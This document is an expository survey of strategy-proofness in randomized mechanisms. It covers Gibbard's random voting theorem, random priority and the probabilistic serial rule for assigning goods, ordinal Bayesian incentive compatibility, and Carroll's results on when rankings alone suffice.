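For a lottery p, let $P_k$ be the chance of getting one of Ann's k best outcomes, and define $Q_k$ similarly for a lottery q. Then p *stochastically dominates* q if $P_k\ge Q_k$ for every k. Suppose Ann ranks a first, b second and c third. A lottery p that gives a, b and c with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 dominates a lottery q that gives them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, because $P_1=0.5$ exceeds $Q_1=0.4$, $P_2=0.8$ exceeds $Q_2=0.7$, and $P_3=Q_3=1$. But neither b for certain nor the even chance of a or c dominates the other, because the gamble offers a higher chance of a, while b for certain offers a higher chance of something at least as good as b.

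One lottery dominates another exactly when it has at least as high an expected utility under every utility function that fits the ranking. To see why, think of Ann's utility as a staircase. She always gets at least $u(x_m)$, and she gains the step from $x_{k+1}$ up to $x_k$ with probability $P_k$. The difference between the expected utilities of p and q is therefore

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}\big(u(x_k)-u(x_{k+1})\big)\,(P_k-Q_k).$$

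If u fits a strict ranking, every step is positive. So if p dominates q, no term is negative, and p's expected utility is at least as high as q's whatever the sizes of the steps. If p doesn't dominate q, then $P_k$ is less than $Q_k$ for some k. If the corresponding step is 1 and all the others are small enough, q has the higher expected utility.

### Truth-telling for every utility function

Suppose a mechanism collects only rankings. Truth-telling is then best for everyone with Ann's ranking only if, whatever the others report, the lottery from reporting that ranking stochastically dominates the lottery from any other report. Gibbard (1977) defined strategy-proofness this way in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, requiring that nobody gain by misreporting under any utility scale that fits her ranking. Carroll studied the separate question of when a designer should use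 only rankings.

A weaker condition requires only that no lie lead to a lottery that dominates the one from reporting honestly. In many pairs of lotteries, neither dominates the other, so a rule can meet this condition even though some people would gain by lying.

The strong condition limits how a small lie can change the lottery. Suppose Ann ranks a just above b and considers swapping them in her report. The outcomes above both form the same top group in either ranking. If the first ranking is her true one, reporting it must give her at least as high a chance of an outcome in that group as reporting the second. If the second is her true one, the reverse must hold, so the chance is the same for both reports. The same argument applies to every other top group that contains both a and b or neither. The swap can therefore only move probability between a and b, and it must not lower the chance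 of b, which she has moved up. These two conditions are also sufficient, as Gibbard proved, because Ann can turn her true ranking into any false one by a series of swaps, each of which either changes nothing or moves probability from an outcome she likes more to one she likes less.

### Gibbard's theorem on random voting rules

Gibbard gives two simple examples of strategy-proof random voting rules. One draws a ballot at random and picks its top-ranked outcome. The other draws two outcomes at random and holds a majority vote between them, using the submitted rankings. Under the second rule, a false ranking can matter only if it reverses a voter's vote on the pair, and then it helps the outcome she likes less.

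All other strategy-proof rules are built from similar parts. A rule is *unilateral* if only one voter's ballot can affect the result, and *duple* if it always picks one of the same two outcomes. By Gibbard's theorem, when voters strictly rank finitely many outcomes, a random voting rule is strategy-proof if and only if it is a probability mixture of strategy-proof rules that are each unilateral or duple. The parts must be strategy-proof themselves, since a rule that picks the outcome Ann ranks last is unilateral but gives her a reason to lie.

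Gibbard proves this by tracking how much probability moves from a to b when Ann swaps them. If Bob swaps a different pair of neighbouring outcomes on his ballot, that pair leaves out at least one of a and b. Bob's swap doesn't change the chance of the outcome left out, whether or not Ann has made hers, so Ann's swap has the same effect before and after Bob's. That effect can therefore depend on the other ballots only through how they rank a against b. Gibbard then shows that the effect is a sum of two parts, one that depends only on Ann's ballot and one that depends only on how everyone ranks a against b. The unilateral rules in the mixture account for the first part and the duple rules for the second.

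Duple rules can pick an outcome even when everyone prefers another. If everyone ranks a above b above c, the rule that draws a random pair picks b whenever it draws b and c. If we require every outcome a rule might pick to be efficient, and there are three or more outcomes, the only strategy-proof rules left are *random dictatorships*, which give each voter a fixed chance of having her favourite chosen. This is less bleak than the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for rules without lotteries, because a random dictatorship can give every voter the same chance.

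But random dictatorship handles compromises badly. Suppose Ann ranks a above b above c, Bob ranks c above b above a, and each values the best outcome at 1, b at 0.9 and the worst at 0. Drawing one of their ballots at random gives each 0.5 on average, so both would be better off with b for certain. If b were worth only 0.1, both would prefer the draw. Gibbard shows that a strategy-proof rule must be an ordinary dictatorship if it never leaves room for such an improvement, whatever utilities fit the rankings.

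### Assigning goods by lottery

When each person is to get one good, the usual random rule is *random priority*. The organiser draws an order at random, and people take turns choosing their favourite remaining good. Random priority is strategy-proof for the same reason a serial-quota mechanism is, and every assignment it can produce is efficient. But in *A new solution to the random assignment problem*, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001) found a kind of waste in it.

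Suppose Ann and Bob rank four goods a, b, c, d, while Carol and Dan rank them b, a, d, c. The first two people in the order always take a and b. Ann gets a if she comes first, or if she comes second and Carol or Dan came first, so her chance of a is

$$\frac14+\frac14\cdot\frac23=\frac5{12}.$$

If she comes second after Bob, which has a chance of 1/12, she gets b. The last two people divide c and d in the same way, so she has a 5/12 chance of getting c and a 1/12 chance of getting d. Carol and Dan have the same chances of getting their own first, second, third and fourth choices.

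| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random priority | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| Probabilistic serial rule | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

The second row dominates the first for all four people. Each person's chance of getting one of their two favorite goods is 1/2 in both rows, but the chance of getting their favorite rises from 5/12 to 1/2, and the chance of avoiding their least favorite rises from 11/12 to 1. Under random priority, Ann has a small chance of b and Carol has an equal chance of a, and both would gain by exchanging these chances before the draw. After the draw, a similar exchange may be impossible. If Ann and Bob come first, one of them gets b, but neither Carol nor Dan has a to offer in return.

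The second row comes from Bogomolnaia and Moulin's *probabilistic serial rule*, which Che and Kojima (2010) describe in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Probabilistic Serial and Random Priority Mechanisms*. The rule treats each good as a unit of probability that people eat, all at the same speed, from time 0 to time 1. Everyone eats her favourite among the goods that remain, and the amount she has eaten of a good is her chance of getting it. Here Ann and Bob share a while Carol and Dan share b. Both goods run out at time 1/2, after which Ann and Bob share c and Carol and Dan share d. A single coin toss can produce these probabilities. On heads Ann gets a, Bob c, Carol b and Dan d, and on tails Ann and Bob swap goods, as do Carol and Dan. A theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann guarantees that every such table of probabilities can be produced by some lottery over definite assignments.

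Bogomolnaia and Moulin call a random assignment *ordinally efficient* if no other assignment dominates it for everyone. The serial rule always produces such an assignment if people report truthfully. *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations* (2024) argues that other definitions of efficiency are also reasonable, because dominance leaves so many lotteries unranked. An ordinally efficient assignment can still look poor to someone who knows the utilities. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol all rank three goods in the order a, b, c, so the serial rule gives each person a one-third chance of every good. All three value a at 1 and c at 0, but b is worth 0.9 to Ann and only 0.1 to Bob and Carol. Ann would rather have b for certain, and Bob and Carol would rather toss a coin for a and c, which raises their average utility from about 0.37 to 0.5.

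#### A profitable lie

The serial rule's drawback is that people can sometimes gain by lying. *Partial Strategyproofness* (Mennle and Seuken, 2014) gives an example with three people and three goods. Ann ranks them a, b, c; Bob ranks them b, a, c; and Carol ranks them b, c, a.

- If Ann tells the truth, she eats a alone while the others finish b at time 1/2. Bob then joins her at a, which runs out at time 3/4. She gets a with probability 3/4 and c with probability 1/4.
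- If she claims to prefer b, all three eat b, and it runs out at time 1/3. Ann and Bob then share a until time 5/6. She gets a with probability 1/2, b with probability 1/3 and c with probability 1/6.

If Ann lies, she gets some of b before it runs out, a is still available afterward, and she has less time left at the end for c. Neither lottery dominates the other. If a is worth 1 to her and c is worth 0, she gains by lying when b is worth more than 0.75. The serial rule still satisfies the weaker condition, because no lie leads to a lottery that dominates the one from honest reporting.

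Mennle and Seuken use the cutoff to measure how well a mechanism resists manipulation. They set each person's lowest utility to zero and call a mechanism *r-partially strategy-proof* if truth-telling is best for everyone who values each good at no more than r times any good she prefers to it. With three people and three goods, r is exactly 3/4 for the serial rule. Organisers can therefore tell participants when truth-telling is sure to be best, rather than only that they might gain by lying. For voting, Lederer's *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* similarly relaxes Gibbard's condition by requiring truth-telling to be best only for a chosen set of utility functions.

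Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that, with four or more people, no mechanism that collects rankings is both strategy-proof and ordinally efficient while giving people with the same ranking the same lottery. With three people, random priority has all three properties. Collecting intensities doesn't remove this conflict when efficiency is measured by expected utility. As Mennle and Seuken report, Lin Zhou proved in 1990 that no mechanism combines this kind of efficiency with strategy-proofness and symmetry.

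#### Many copies of each good

The two rules differ less when there are many copies of each good, such as seats at the same school. Suppose there are q copies of each of the four goods, 2q people with Ann's ranking and 2q with Carol's. The serial rule gives everyone the same chances as before. Under random priority, Ann's chance of getting b falls from about 8.3% with one copy to 3.1% with ten and 1.0% with a hundred, because a random order of many people rarely puts far more people with one ranking than the other near the front. Che and Kojima prove that, in general, the two rules' assignments converge as the number of copies grows.

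The incentive to lie shrinks too. With q copies of each good and q people with each of the three rankings in Mennle and Seuken's example, Ann gains by lying only if b is worth more than

$$1-\frac{1}{4q}$$

to her. The cutoff is 0.75 for one copy and 0.975 for ten. Kojima and Manea (2010), in *Incentives in the probabilistic serial mechanism*, prove a general result of this kind. For a fixed list of types of good and a person with a given utility function, truth-telling is best under the serial rule whatever the others report, as long as there are enough copies of each type. How many copies are enough depends on her utility function. For any given q, someone who finds a and b almost equally good may still gain by lying, though she gains very little.

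Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi (2025), in *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, strengthen this. They round the reported distribution of preferences to a point on a randomly placed grid, so that one person's report usually has no effect on the calculation. As the market grows, the probability that truth-telling is best for everybody at once, whatever the others do, approaches 1. A coarser grid gives people a stronger incentive to report truthfully but makes the assignment less efficient. One special case of the mechanism is a version of the serial rule.

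These results give cities some reason to keep random priority, which is easier to explain. Che and Kojima cite Parag Pathak, who compared the two rules using data for about 8,000 New York students and found that many did better under the serial rule, but only slightly. They also mention Manea's (2009) finding that random priority is almost certain to produce some ordinal inefficiency in large markets. The two findings are compatible, since an inefficiency can be both very likely and very small. However, large numbers don't help with every kind of uncertainty. Che and Kojima show that if people don't know how popular each good is, no symmetric mechanism is both strategy-proof and ordinally efficient, even in an idealised market with a continuum of people.

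### When the uncertainty comes from other people

Even a rule that uses no chance gives a participant a lottery if she doesn't know what the others will report. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each vote for a, b or c. The outcome with the most votes wins, and if all three votes differ, Carol's vote decides. Ann ranks the outcomes c, b, a, and she thinks Bob and Carol vote honestly and independently. The table gives her chances of each outcome, first if she thinks each of them is equally likely to vote for a, b or c, and then if she thinks each votes for a, b and c with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1.

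| Ann's beliefs | Ann votes for | c wins | b wins | a wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All votes equally likely | c | 5/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| | b | 2/9 | 5/9 | 2/9 |
| 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 | c | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| | b | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

With the first beliefs, the honest vote dominates. With the second, a vote for b lowers the chance of her worst outcome, and it is the better choice if b is worth more than about 0.47 to her on a scale where a is worth 0 and c is worth 1.

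*Ordinal Bayesian Incentive Compatible Representations of Committees* (d'Aspremont and Peleg, 1988) uses this kind of comparison to relax strategy-proofness. Each report Ann might make gives her a lottery over outcomes, with probabilities that depend on her beliefs about the others' rankings, assuming they report truthfully. A rule is *ordinally Bayesian incentive compatible*, or OBIC, if the lottery from her true ranking dominates the lottery from every other report, and the same holds for everyone else. Such a rule is therefore Bayesian incentive compatible for every set of utilities that fits the rankings. A rule that is OBIC for all possible beliefs is strategy-proof, because those beliefs include being certain of what the others will report.

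D'Aspremont and Peleg wanted rules that respect the distribution of power in a committee. For example, if a committee of three decides by majority, any two members who share a favourite should be certain to get it. With three or more outcomes, no strategy-proof rule guarantees this, even if it uses lotteries. Only random dictatorships could qualify, and they sometimes pick the third member's favourite. Using the weaker condition instead of strategy-proofness, d'Aspremont and Peleg construct rules for committees in which at least one member has a veto, under some further assumptions.

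#### What uniform beliefs permit

Majumdar and Sen found that many voting rules are OBIC when people consider all rankings equally likely and independent. A rule only needs to be neutral between the outcomes and satisfy *elementary monotonicity*, which means that a winning outcome still wins if someone moves it up one place in their ranking. The rule with Carol in the chair has both properties.

Dasgupta and Mishra (2021), in *Ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility in random assignment model*, first circulated in 2020, extend this result to assigning goods by lottery. Elementary monotonicity then requires that moving b just above a in one's report never lower one's chance of b or raise one's chance of a. Their proof has three steps:

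- By neutrality and uniform beliefs, Ann's average chance of getting the good that she puts in a given place doesn't depend on which good it is.
- By monotonicity, this chance is at least as high for her first place as for her second, at least as high for her second as for her third, and so on.
- A false ranking therefore leaves the list of chances the same and only attaches them to different goods. The truth attaches the highest chance to the good she likes best, the next highest to her second choice, and so on, so it dominates every lie.

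The serial rule meets both conditions. With three people and three goods, it gives someone with uniform beliefs her reported first choice about 66% of the time, her second 24% and her third 11%. If Ann's first choice is a and her second is b, reporting them in reverse lowers her chance of getting a from 66% to 24% and raises her chance of getting b from 24% to 66%. The lie that helped her in Mennle and Seuken's example worked because she knew the other people's rankings.

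#### Back to dictatorship

Majumdar and Sen's other result shows that uniform beliefs are a special case. Suppose there are at least three outcomes, people may have any strict ranking, and a rule picks an outcome whenever everyone ranks it first. If beliefs are independent and *generic*, the rule is OBIC only if it is dictatorial. Mishra (2014), in *A Foundation for Dominant Strategy Voting Mechanisms*, explains that beliefs are generic if no two different sets of reports by the other people have the same probability. Almost all independent beliefs are generic, in that the exceptions have measure zero.

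The rule with Carol in the chair shows why such coincidences matter. If Ann swaps b and c, the average chance of a must stay the same, by the two-way argument about neighbouring outcomes. When Ann votes for c, a wins if Carol votes for a and Bob votes for a or b. When Ann votes for b, a wins if Carol votes for a and Bob votes for a or c. The two chances are equal only if Bob is exactly as likely to vote for b as for c. Generic beliefs exclude such equalities between different sets of reports. An OBIC rule must then make a win against exactly the same reports before and after Ann's swap, so the requirement applies to each case and not just to the average.

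Mishra uses this reasoning to prove that, with generic independent beliefs, a rule without lotteries that satisfies elementary monotonicity is OBIC if and only if it is strategy-proof. This holds when people may have any ranking, when preferences are single-peaked, and in some single-crossing domains. When preferences are single-peaked, the strategy-proof rules include non-dictatorial ones such as the median, so the result doesn't always lead to dictatorship.

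Without elementary monotonicity, strange rules can pass the test. In Mishra's example, three people choose between a and b, and the option with fewer votes wins unless the vote is unanimous. Ann, one of the three, gets her way exactly when the other two agree. If each of those two favours a with probability 0.7, they agree 58% of the time, so voting honestly is best for her on average. But if she knew they disagreed, she would vote for the option she dislikes.

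The word "generic" may also make the dictatorship result sound broader than it is. Mishra points out that generic beliefs must treat people differently. If Ann thinks Bob and Carol are equally likely to have any given ranking, then "Bob has this ranking and Carol has that one" is as likely as the reverse, and her beliefs aren't generic. The result therefore doesn't cover models in which everyone's preferences come from the same distribution, which economists often use.

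Lotteries allow slightly more voting rules to be ordinally Bayesian incentive compatible (OBIC). In *Ordinally Bayesian incentive compatible probabilistic voting rules*, Majumdar and Roy (2021) show that with three outcomes and generic beliefs, the only neutral and efficient OBIC rules are random dictatorships. This does not always hold with four or more outcomes. Karmokar, Majumdar and Roy (2024) find some generic beliefs for which an OBIC rule can give compromise candidates a positive chance. But if a rule uses only finitely many different lotteries, it must be a random dictatorship to be OBIC under a suitable version of genericity.

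For assigning goods, Dasgupta and Mishra keep the assumption that everyone's ranking comes from one common distribution, but require a mechanism to remain OBIC if that distribution changes slightly. When Ann swaps two neighbouring goods in her reported ranking, her average chance of getting any third good must not change. The change in this chance is a polynomial in the probabilities of the rankings, and a polynomial that is zero for all nearby probabilities is zero everywhere. The swap therefore never affects her chance of getting the third good, whatever the others report. Together with elementary monotonicity, this property makes the mechanism strategy-proof. Even without monotonicity, this property is enough for Bogomolnaia and Moulin's impossibility to hold with four or more people. The serial rule is OBIC under exactly uniform beliefs, but with four or more people it can't remain OBIC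 for all distributions close to uniform.

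## When is a designer justified in asking only for rankings?

Organisers often ask only for rankings because people find them easier to report than intensities of preference. *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations* likewise notes that people may struggle to put their preferences over lotteries into words. This is a good argument against asking for a complete list of utilities, but a weaker one against asking someone which of two lotteries she prefers.

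A designer who wants high total utility has reason to ask how strongly people prefer some outcomes to others. Kim, in *Ordinal versus cardinal voting rules* (2017), shows that when the alternatives look alike in advance, an incentive compatible rule that collects intensities can produce more total utility than any rule based on rankings. Carroll considers whether a designer whose goal depends only on how people rank the outcomes ever needs to ask for more than rankings.

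### Three rankings and two lotteries

She does in Carroll's first example, outlined earlier. In full, it has four outcomes, which Ann ranks in one of three ways:

| Ann's ranking, from best to worst | Acceptable lotteries |
|---|---|
| a, d, b, c | An even chance of a or d |
| b, c, a, d | An even chance of b or c |
| a, b, c, d | Either of the two |

The designer can let Ann choose between the two lotteries. If she has the first ranking, she chooses the lottery between a and d, because she prefers both to b and c. If she has the second, she chooses the lottery between b and c, because she prefers both to a and d. If she has the third, either choice is acceptable.

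A designer who asks Ann only for her ranking must decide in advance which lottery each ranking leads to. Suppose the first ranking leads to an even chance of a or d, and the second to an even chance of b or c. Ann has the third ranking, which puts a first, then b, c and d. She values a at 1 and d at 0, so the lottery over a and d is worth 0.5 to her. If the third ranking also leads to that lottery, and she values b at 0.9 and c at 0.8, she will claim to have the second ranking, because the lottery over b and c is worth 0.85 to her. If the third ranking leads to the lottery over b and c instead, someone who agrees with Ann about a and d but values b at 0.2 and c at 0.1 will claim to have the first ranking, because the lottery over b and c is worth only 0.15 to them.

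Mixing the two lotteries doesn't help, even if the designer finds every mixture acceptable. To stop anyone with the third ranking from reporting the first, a mixture must give *a* with probability at least 1/2, which only the lottery between *a* and *d* does. To stop them from reporting the second, it must never give *d*, which is true only of the lottery between *b* and *c*.

Carroll notes that the designer's goal in this example could come from a concern for fairness and efficiency towards other people, though it may look arbitrary. Picking one of two lotteries is arguably no harder than ranking four outcomes, so simplicity isn't a reason to prefer the ranking here.

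### Goals for which rankings are enough

The example works only if the goal involves lotteries and leaves the designer some choice. Carroll shows that if either feature is missing, rankings are enough for a designer who wants to succeed however strong people's preferences are.

If the goal assigns exactly one lottery to each combination of rankings, the outcome of any mechanism that achieves it can't depend on how strongly people prefer one option to another. The only remaining question is whether people report their rankings truthfully. If someone could gain by lying under some utility function that fits her ranking, the designer would fail to achieve the goal whenever she had that utility function.

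If only sure outcomes can satisfy the goal, the designer can start from any strategy-proof mechanism that achieves it and choose one utility function to represent each ranking. The new mechanism collects rankings and runs the original mechanism on the utility functions chosen for them. Truth-telling is still best because people compare only sure outcomes, and everyone with the same ranking compares those in the same way.

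A designer is also justified in asking only for rankings when there is only one person and the goal is a list of acceptable outcomes for each of her possible rankings, with any lottery over the list allowed. If her favourite outcome under some ranking isn't acceptable, no report may lead to it, or she would make that report. The designer can therefore strike that outcome out for every ranking. The designer repeats this with the remaining outcomes until no more need striking out, then gives her an acceptable favourite from those left. Carroll shows that if none are left, there are extreme utility functions for which no mechanism works, even one that collects intensities.

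With three people, rankings may not be enough. In Carroll's counterexample, which has eleven outcomes, Ann's and Bob's incentive constraints form a circle of inequalities. Each of eight probabilities must be at least as large as the next, so all eight are equal, and the designer has to toss a fair coin although the goal never mentions one. For one pair of rankings by Ann and Bob, Carol's report then matters in the following way:

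- With one ranking, she must get a coin toss between a and b.
- With another, she must get a coin toss between a′ and b′.
- With a third, in which a is above a′, a′ above b′ and b′ above b, all four outcomes are acceptable.

If Carol has the third ranking, the first toss could give her the best or the worst of the four, so her choice between the tosses depends on how strongly she prefers some of the four to others. The designer can let her choose, but can't achieve the goal from rankings alone.

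### Intensities that depend on other people

In Carroll's main theorem, the designer's task is harder because people's intensities can depend on what others know. Carol's *type* now consists of everything she knows. Her type alone determines her ranking, but her utility numbers may also depend on Ann's and Bob's types. For example, Carol may be sure she prefers one school to another, while Ann knows something about the teachers that would strengthen or weaken that preference. Economists call such preferences *interdependent*.

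If Bob lies about what he knows, the designer may also misjudge Ann's utilities, so requiring truth-telling to be best against every possible lie would be too strict. Carroll instead requires an *ex post equilibrium*, in which truth-telling is best for each person whatever the others' types are, as long as the others tell the truth.

The mechanism that let Carol choose no longer works under interdependence. Ann and Bob both prefer a to a′ and b to b′, so they would both like Carol to choose the toss between a and b. If Carol's choice depends on what Ann knows, Ann may lie about what she knows.

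Carroll's Theorem 1 has four assumptions:

- There are at least two people.
- Everyone ranks the outcomes strictly.
- For each combination of rankings, the set of acceptable lotteries is *closed*, meaning that if a sequence of acceptable lotteries converges, its limit is acceptable too.
- For every pattern of interdependent intensities that fits the rankings, some mechanism achieves the goal in ex post equilibrium.

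The conclusion is that a mechanism that collects only rankings also achieves the goal, and that under this mechanism telling the truth is best for a person with any utility function that fits their ranking.

Under the fourth assumption, the designer knows the pattern but not people's types, and can use a different mechanism for each pattern. So if rankings aren't enough to achieve a goal, there is at least one pattern for which no mechanism achieves that goal.

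The set must be closed to exclude goals that a designer can approach but never reach. Suppose the goal is to give Ann b for certain if she ranks b first, a second and c third. If she ranks a first, b second and c third, she must get a lottery between a and c, each with a positive chance. Carroll allows only finitely many types in each pattern, so if the chance of a is high enough, every type that ranks a first prefers the lottery to b. But no chance below 1 is high enough for all utility functions. If a is worth 1 and c is worth 0, a lottery with a 99.9% chance of a is worse than b for someone who values b at 0.9995.

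### Why the lotteries must be equal

The proof is easiest to follow with two people, Ann and Bob, and three outcomes, a, b and c. It starts with a block of four cells in which all of Ann's types have the same ranking, and so do all of Bob's. Here u₁ and u₂ are any two utility functions that fit Ann's ranking, v₁ and v₂ are any two that fit Bob's, and w is a small change to the utilities of the three outcomes. The rankings are strict, so a small enough change does not alter them.

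| | Bob's type 1 | Bob's type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's type 1 | Ann u₁, Bob v₁, lottery p | Ann u₂ − w, Bob v₁ + w, lottery q |
| Ann's type 2 | Any utilities that fit the rankings | Ann u₂, Bob v₂, lottery r |

Write w·p for the average of w under the lottery p, and likewise for other utilities and lotteries. In the top row, neither of Bob's types may gain by imitating the other:

$$v_1\cdot p\ge v_1\cdot q,\qquad (v_1+w)\cdot q\ge (v_1+w)\cdot p.$$

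Adding these inequalities cancels v₁ and leaves w·q ≥ w·p. In the right-hand column, neither of Ann's types may gain by imitating the other:

$$(u_2-w)\cdot q\ge (u_2-w)\cdot r,\qquad u_2\cdot r\ge u_2\cdot q.$$

Adding these gives w·r ≥ w·q. So w·r is at least as large as w·p, whatever utilities Ann and Bob have in the top left and bottom right cells.

Carroll then joins many blocks into a staircase. Ann and Bob each have seven types with the same ranking, and the blocks run down the diagonal of a seven-by-seven table, from the cell where both have type 1 to the cell where both have type 7. Three routes connect these two cells, each with its own small change w. The routes use different cells off the diagonal, so they don't conflict. Seven types are enough because the distance from 1 to 7 is six, which divides evenly into steps of one, two or three.

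| Change w to the utilities of a, b and c | Types along the route | What can't fall from the first cell to the last |
|---|---|---|
| (δ, −δ, 0) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | Chance of a minus chance of b |
| (0, δ, −δ) | 1, 3, 5, 7 | Chance of b minus chance of c |
| (−δ, 0, δ) | 1, 4, 7 | Chance of c minus chance of a |

The three changes add up to zero, and so do the three differences in the last column. If none of the differences can fall, all three must stay the same, because a rise in one would require a fall in another. Since the chances of a, b and c add up to 1, the last cell must contain the same lottery as the first.

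This step of the proof requires interdependence. Without it, Ann's utilities would be constant along each row and Bob's down each column, so the three routes could not use changes in different directions.

Any utilities that fit the rankings can be used at the two ends of the staircase. Carroll gives each person's best, middle and worst outcomes utilities of 1, ε and 0 at one end, where ε is tiny, so people there care almost only about the chance of their best outcome. At the other end the utilities are 1, 1 − ε and 0, so people care almost only about avoiding their worst.

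Carroll builds a staircase like this for every combination of rankings. A mechanism that works for the whole pattern must give the same lottery at both ends of each staircase, so the designer can treat that lottery as the result of reporting the rankings. Truth-telling at the first end implies that nobody can raise her chance of getting her best outcome by more than ε by reporting another ranking, and truth-telling at the other end implies the same for her chance of getting one of her two best. As ε goes to zero, these conditions become stochastic dominance. The limiting lotteries are acceptable because the goal is closed.

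Carroll's theorem holds even with very little interdependence. Each person can prefer each outcome to the next by more than 1 unit of utility, while other people's information changes that person's utilities by only a tiny amount. But the designer must allow for many types with the same ranking. If each ranking had only one type, the counterexample with three people would still work, because Ann and Bob would have no other type with the same ranking to imitate.

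### Ties and other attitudes to risk

The staircase can fail when people have ties. If Ann is indifferent between a and a′, any small change to her utilities must be the same for both to keep her indifferent. The blocks then give no information about probability that moves from a to a′.

Carroll changes the three-person counterexample to show that the theorem itself also fails. Suppose Ann and Bob are indifferent between a and a′, and between b and b′. They no longer care which coin toss Carol chooses, so they have no reason to lie about information that affects her choice. Letting her choose now works under every pattern of interdependence, but rankings are still not enough.

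Theorem 1 therefore covers voting with strict rankings but not school assignment, where ties are unavoidable because each family typically cares only about its own child's school.

Carroll's solution allows for people who don't follow expected utility. A designer who collects only rankings can accommodate them without giving anything up. If telling the truth leads to a lottery that dominates every alternative, it is best for anyone who prefers dominating lotteries, including people who choose as in the Allais paradox. For a designer who wants this robustness from every mechanism, there is a theorem that doesn't require strict rankings, though it still requires at least two people, closed goals and interdependence. Truth-telling must also be best for every belief about the others' types, because without expected utility an action can be best whatever the others' types are and still not be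 best when those types are uncertain.

Carroll proves this with people who distort probabilities by ordering outcomes from worst to best and squaring the cumulative probabilities. Suppose a lottery has a 1% chance of a bad outcome, a 98% chance of a middling one and a 1% chance of a good one. The bad outcome gets a weight of 0.01², or 0.0001. The bad and middling outcomes together get 0.99², or 0.9801, which leaves 0.0199 for the good one. The good outcome therefore gets about 200 times the weight of the bad one, although they are equally likely.

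Suppose Ann has such preferences and is almost certain that Bob has a type for which every outcome gives her about the same middling utility. She will choose the report that gives her the highest chance of something better than middling if Bob has another type. By varying the middling level, Carroll can make her care about the chance of her favourite outcomes, then of her favourites and second favourites together, and so on. Truth-telling is best in all these cases only if it leads to a dominating lottery. Ties don't matter because Carroll never changes the utilities of tied outcomes separately.

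Carroll uses this theorem to extend Bogomolnaia and Moulin's impossibility result for assigning goods. No mechanism, even one that collects intensities, can guarantee ordinal efficiency and equal treatment while allowing for interdependence and such attitudes to risk. But the proof uses strong probability distortions and a lot of interdependence. Carroll leaves open whether small departures from expected utility would be enough.

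### Continuity instead of interdependence

In *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*, Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016) reach a similar conclusion without interdependence. They assume that people rank outcomes strictly and maximise expected utility, and that every positive utility function that fits an allowed ranking is possible. If a mechanism that collects these functions is strategy-proof and *uniformly continuous* for each ranking, it can use only the rankings.

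Uniform continuity means that two reports with the same ranking and nearly the same utility numbers must lead to nearly the same lottery. The same standard of closeness must work whether the numbers are large or small.

The first step of the argument shows that Ann's lottery doesn't change when all her utilities are multiplied by a positive constant or have a constant added. These changes don't affect how she ranks lotteries, so if her reports before and after the change led to different lotteries, she would have to be indifferent between them. Her payoff from truth-telling is a convex function of her utilities, and the lottery she gets is its slope. Where she has two different best lotteries, the function has a kink, and a convex function has kinks only on a set of measure zero. Continuity then rules out different lotteries at the kinks too.

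For the second step, suppose Ann's utilities for a, b and c are either (100, 90, 0) or (100, 10, 0). By the first step, dividing each list by 1,000 doesn't change the lottery it leads to. The lists are then (0.1, 0.09, 0) and (0.1, 0.01, 0), and dividing by larger numbers brings them as close together as we like. By uniform continuity, the two lotteries must also be as close as we like, so they are the same.

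Ordinary continuity isn't enough for the second step. Ehlers and colleagues give an example for people who rank a above b above c. Let θ be the utility of b on a scale where a is worth 1 and c is worth 0. The mechanism gives the three outcomes with probabilities

$$\frac12-\frac{\theta^2}{4},\qquad \frac{\theta}{2},\qquad \frac12-\frac{\theta}{2}+\frac{\theta^2}{4}.$$

Someone who reports θ′ instead of θ loses (θ − θ′)²/4, so truth-telling is best. The mechanism responds smoothly to intensity. A person with θ = 0.9 has a 45% chance of getting b, and a person with θ = 0.1 has a 5% chance. But the mechanism isn't uniformly continuous, because the utility lists (0.1, 0.09, 0) and (0.1, 0.01, 0) also lead to these two lotteries, and they still do when divided by a million, which makes the lists almost identical.

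An earlier draft, *Continuous Cardinal Incentive Compatible Mechanisms are Ordinal* (2014), called the continuity condition "mild". Carroll considers uniform continuity a strong requirement and points out that if it also applied across different rankings, the mechanism would have to ignore the reports completely. The same shrinking argument applies, because utilities with different rankings are also close together near zero.

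How reasonable the condition is depends on what the utility numbers mean. If they only describe choices between lotteries, their scale is arbitrary and values near zero have no special meaning. Setting the utility of the best outcome to 1 and the worst to 0 then makes the mechanism with θ uniformly continuous, although it still uses intensities. Ehlers and colleagues have in mind utilities with natural units, such as the time people need to reach a public facility. With such units, a designer might want to avoid large changes in the lottery when people who hardly care make small mistakes. Even so, the condition excludes the solution to Carroll's first example, because when Ann ranks the outcomes a, b, c, d, her lottery switches abruptly once the combined utility of b and c exceeds that of a and d.

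The first step of the argument needs only ordinary continuity and is useful by itself. For example, suppose people give each option a positive score, and each option is chosen with probability proportional to its total score. Someone who doubles all her scores still ranks lotteries the same way but usually changes these probabilities. Because the rule also responds continuously to the scores, it can't be strategy-proof.

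The results also cover Bayesian incentive compatibility for any beliefs, if one replaces the lottery with the average chances a person expects. When people divide goods, the strategy-proof version again requires non-bossiness.

### Asking for part of a ranking

Organisers often ask for less than a full ranking. In *Constrained preference elicitation*, Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2021) mention New York's high school match, which asks students for their top 12 schools out of hundreds. They study a designer who wants only partial information about a person's ranking and can reward her with outcomes. They require strict incentives, because otherwise a mechanism that ignored the answers would satisfy the definition. The truth must therefore lead to a lottery that dominates the lottery from any lie and differs from it.

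A designer can always learn a person's whole ranking of a finite set of outcomes by asking for it, drawing two outcomes at random, and giving the person the one they ranked higher. Asking for less than the whole ranking can make it impossible to guarantee truthful answers.

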